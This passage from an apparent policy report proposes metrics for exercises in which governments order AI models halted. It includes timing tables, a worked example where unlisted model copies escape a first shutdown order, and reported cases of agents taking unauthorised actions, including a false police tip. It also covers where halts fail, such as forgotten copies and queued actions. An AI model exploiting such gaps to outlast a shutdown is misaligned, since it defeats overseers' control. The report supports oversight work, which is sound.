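| Time to decision | Time the companies receive a decision − time of first evidence | A decision not to halt counts |
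| Time to execution | Time the last dangerous copy stops − time of first evidence | Use exercise control's records, not the company's message |
| Time to confirmation | Time an outsider verifies the stop − time of first evidence | The outsider must not work for a company that carried out the order |
| Copies stopped | Copies stopped ÷ copies that exercise control knows are running | Count when officials first announce that the halt is complete |
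| Services on a fallback | Essential services at an agreed minimum level ÷ essential services that lost the model | Count one hour after each service loses the model |
| Wrongly stopped services | Services that players could safely have spared ÷ all services stopped | Judge by what players knew or could have learned by asking |
| Time to a justified restart | Time service returns with every condition met − time the last copy stopped | After a premature restart, the clock keeps running |

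Steps can overlap, because a government may cut off suspect accounts before anyone knows whose agents are using them. Timing every step from the same starting point avoids arguments about when each one began, and evaluators can still subtract one time from another to find the slow part.

OpenAI's new shutdown system shows why the separate times matter. In November the company announced Control Room, which gives every research job an identifier and checks it before a model produces output. It doesn't cover the service that customers use. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that output ends within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, and that if the system itself fails, it blocks all requests. Control Room could shorten the last step to seconds, but not the kind of hesitation that delayed OpenAI's staff in September. According to Financial Express, legal scholar Oren Perez studied 1,213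 AI incidents and found that about 80 percent had no usable stop. In four out of five of those, the missing element was legal rather than technical. So the decision may well be the slowest step in a halt.

The count of copies depends on who keeps the list. The defenders in the invented range trial would have scored 100 percent by their own list of 34 agents, but 78 percent by exercise control's record of 40. Evaluators should report both figures, since the gap shows how much the players could not see. They should also count an agent as stopped only when its software has ended, its passwords no longer work and its queued actions are cancelled. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that a payment instruction may go through after the agent that sent it has ended. A job that Control Room has cut off may also keep running without a model.

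Wrongly stopped services deserve a separate measure because officials who can't see what an AI is doing may switch off too much. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) warns that poor visibility could lead to "excessive system-wide suspension" and proposes judging systems on how well people can observe and contain them.

Planners can take the conditions for restarting from the October practices. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists monitors, logs, limits on outside connections and shutdown mechanisms as things to validate before agents run again. Evaluators should time each service's restart separately, because a company may resume work in stages, as OpenAI did after the July attack.

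Real incidents offer some guidance on targets. OpenAI aims to raise an alert no more than 30 minutes after suspicious activity, according to TechSpot. The UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test on 28 July, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. Both organisations were handling their own agents on machines they controlled, so a national halt will probably be slower. For the time limit, the same article sensibly proposes that people must be able to stop the system within the time the task requires. For a water company, that might be how long its staff can run the pumps by hand.

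### Scoring a decision not to halt

If evaluators measure only how fast players stop a model, players will learn to stop models. Some scenarios should therefore have a right answer of no halt, or a very narrow one, like the version of the Tarvia script with a human attacker. Over several exercises, organisers can then calculate two rates:

- False halts = wide halts ordered in scenarios that did not need one ÷ all such scenarios
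- Missed halts = scenarios that needed a halt and did not get one ÷ all such scenarios

Both rates matter, because a government that never halts anything has no false halts and one that always halts has no missed ones.

A good decision can still turn out badly, so evaluators should also judge the players' reasoning before the players learn the truth. They could award one point each for stating the best evidence and how it could be wrong, taking a narrower step in the meantime, comparing the harm of halting with the harm of waiting, warning the organisations at risk, and setting a time and an event that would reopen the decision. The same points apply whether or not the minister orders a halt.

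Comparing the harms takes a rough calculation. Suppose a halt would seriously harm 10 patients and prevent an attack that would seriously harm 200. The halt does less expected harm than waiting if the chance of the attack is above 10 ÷ 200, or 5 percent. A minister who puts the chance at 2 percent is right to wait, since the expected harm from waiting is 0.02 × 200 = 4 patients. A minister who puts it at 20 percent and still waits has to give a reason, such as new evidence due in ten minutes. Nobody will know these figures accurately, but players should still write down their estimates, because people who have learned the outcome tend to remember having been more certain than they were.

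The October practices define a near-miss as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one. Officials can use this category to record cases in which they wait. A team that decides against a halt could earn its last point by filing a near-miss report with a date for review.

### A fast order and a slower one

In this invented example, two teams face the same attack, and the first evidence arrives at 09:00. Agents are running on 20 copies of a model: 12 at the developer, six at a cloud company, and two on a test machine missing from the developer's list. The agents can take over any customer's account, so nobody can safely keep the model running even for selected customers. Eight essential services use the model, and the developer's older model could replace it in most of them.

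The fast team identifies the model at 09:30 and at 09:50 orders the developer to switch off "all its AI models". The developer finishes at 10:00, and the minister announces success. At 13:00 a victim reports another login. A second order goes out at 13:20, the last copy stops at 13:40, and an outside engineer confirms it at 14:00. The first order also switched off the older model, which most of the essential services needed as a fallback.

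The slower team takes until 10:00 to identify the model, then asks who else runs it and compares the developer's list with the cloud company's rental records. At 10:40 it orders both companies to stop that model and its derivatives, and warns the eight services. All 20 copies are off by 11:10, and the engineer confirms it at 11:30.

For times, the score is the target divided by the actual time, capped at 100 percent. For copies and fallbacks, it is the share achieved. For wrongly stopped services, it is 100 percent minus the share of services wrongly stopped. Exercise control estimates the restart times, because neither team plays for that long.

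| Measure | Target | Fast team | Score | Slower team | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 60 min | 30 min | 100 | 60 min | 100 |
| Decision | 90 min | 50 min | 100 | 100 min | 90 |
| Execution | 120 min | 280 min | 43 | 130 min | 92 |
| Confirmation | 150 min | 300 min | 50 | 150 min | 100 |
| Copies stopped at the first announcement | 20 | 12 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Essential services on a fallback | 8 | 3 | 38 | 7 | 88 |
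| Wrongly stopped services | None | 20 of 50 | 60 | 0 of 30 | 100 |
| Justified restart | 48 hours | 64 hours | 75 | 48 hours | 100 |
| Average | | | 66 | | 96 |

An evaluator sitting beside the minister, with an HSEEP guide and a 90-minute target, would probably have rated the fast team P (performed without challenges) and the slower team S (performed with some challenges). But the slower team has the higher average score. The fast team does better only on time to decision, which would have to count for more than three quarters of the total to reverse that result.

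Counting the agents' actions is a useful check. Suppose they take 120 actions an hour at full strength and 60 an hour after the developer's copies stop. Against the fast team, they take 120 in the first hour and 220 in the next three hours and 40 minutes, or 340 in total. Against the slower team, they take 260 in two hours and ten minutes. If the fast team's first order had cut them to 20 an hour, they would have taken about 193 in total. The fast team allows fewer actions than the slower team if its first order cuts the agents below about 38 an hour. So a quick, partial stop can be worth ordering, provided that the minister calls it partial and keeps looking for the other copies.

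The best result would have combined both approaches. If the 09:50 order had included the cloud company and the test machine, the agents might have taken only 120 actions. That would require someone to have a list of who runs the model before the attack starts.

Planners should publish all eight figures, because a high average can hide an unacceptable failure, such as a hospital with no fallback. They should use the average to compare teams that played the same script.

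### Who should evaluate

The doctrine puts the lead evaluator on the planning team and recommends evaluators who know the subject. That is sensible, but it means the organiser helps to grade its own exercise. This conflict of interest would be greater in an American halt exercise, because CISA runs Cyber Storm and would also have to verify a real stop under the AI Kill Switch Act. An outside body should at least keep the timestamps and do the scoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would suit this role. In 2023 it reported on the need for performance measures for information sharing in the national cybersecurity strategy.

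Auditors may not know what a model server's logs should look like, so they would need help from engineers. Many of the best engineers work for the companies under test, and an engineer from a competitor might see trade secrets. Former employees and independent AI evaluators are a better choice, if the auditor pays them and chooses which records they examine.

HSEEP evaluators also work on a non-attribution basis, so players can speak freely. With only one developer and two cloud companies in the exercise, replacing their names with letters won't hide much. Each company could get its own full results and the regulator could get all of them, while the public report gives the range.

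Companies will be tempted to report their own halt times, which usually make them look better than they should, even when nobody lies. A company can choose when to start the clock. OpenAI's 35-second figure for Control Room starts when the system receives an instruction, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alerts led to a stop. A company also counts only the copies on its own list, so it misses any it has forgotten.

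Companies can also only report what they notice. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by an executive at the security company Mitiga, cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which went undetected for 72 days. The writer counts more than 80 cases of unauthorised agent actions, against about 30 that four AI companies disclosed between July and October. The tally is his own and he works in the industry that sells protection, but he is right to recommend relying on the logs of the system that received the agent's actions and treating the agent's own account as a claim to be checked. In an exercise, the evaluator should take the time the attack ended from the victim's log and compare it with the time in the developer's log.

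### What a simulated stop cannot prove

Evaluators should label each recorded time as measured, stated or scripted. The time the minister's office took to reach a duty engineer is measured, the estimate in "We could withdraw it in ten minutes" is stated, and a time from a simulation card is scripted. In the example above, the engineer's check at 11:30 would cover only what exercise control had told him about the machines. Adding all three kinds together would give a total that looks precise but has very little evidence to support it.

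A company could replace some of the stated times with measured ones by running Tsipursky's drill during the exercise. It would start a team of harmless agents on its real systems, and its duty staff would stop them with the real tools when the order came. Unlike a telephone exercise, this tests the software that stops agents.

The drill is easier than a real emergency in one way, because the company launched the agents and knows how many there are. A manager who is in on the exercise could remove this advantage by starting one extra, unregistered, harmless copy of a model and recording how long the duty staff take to find it. OpenAI says it continually checks for models running outside Control Room, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, so it should be able to pass this test. If no one finds the copy by the end of the second day, the developer's assurance that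 "everything is off" is much less credible.

Harmless agents, like the weaker agents on a cyber range, are a poor guide to how a capable agent would react to a stop. No exercise could responsibly test that reaction by running a frontier model on systems that people depend on.

### Showing improvement

Hsu points out that closing a repair ticket proves someone did the work, not that the defence improved. Organisers should therefore repeat the test that failed. According to Daily Energy Insider, the executives met again in late March 2024, after GridEx VII, and agreed on the report's recommendations, and the E-ISAC was drawing up an action plan. This follow-up is good practice, but only a second measurement could show whether the plan worked.

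The repeat exercise should keep the formulas, the targets and the number of hidden copies, but change the names, the companies' roles and where the copies are. Otherwise players will remember where to look for the test machine. Suppose five companies play twice and all five stop their copies faster the second time. If each had an even chance of being faster by luck, all five would be faster about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). But an easier script would also speed up every company. Organisers can check for this by giving the new script to a team that missed the first exercise. If that team does as well as the returning ones, the script probably got easier.

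Two years is a long time between measurements, and many of the people who learned something from one exercise will have changed jobs by the next. Between exercises, a regulator could call each company's emergency number once a quarter, unannounced and at a weekend, and record how long it takes to reach somebody who can withdraw a model. The call costs almost nothing, and a company can't rehearse for it on the day.
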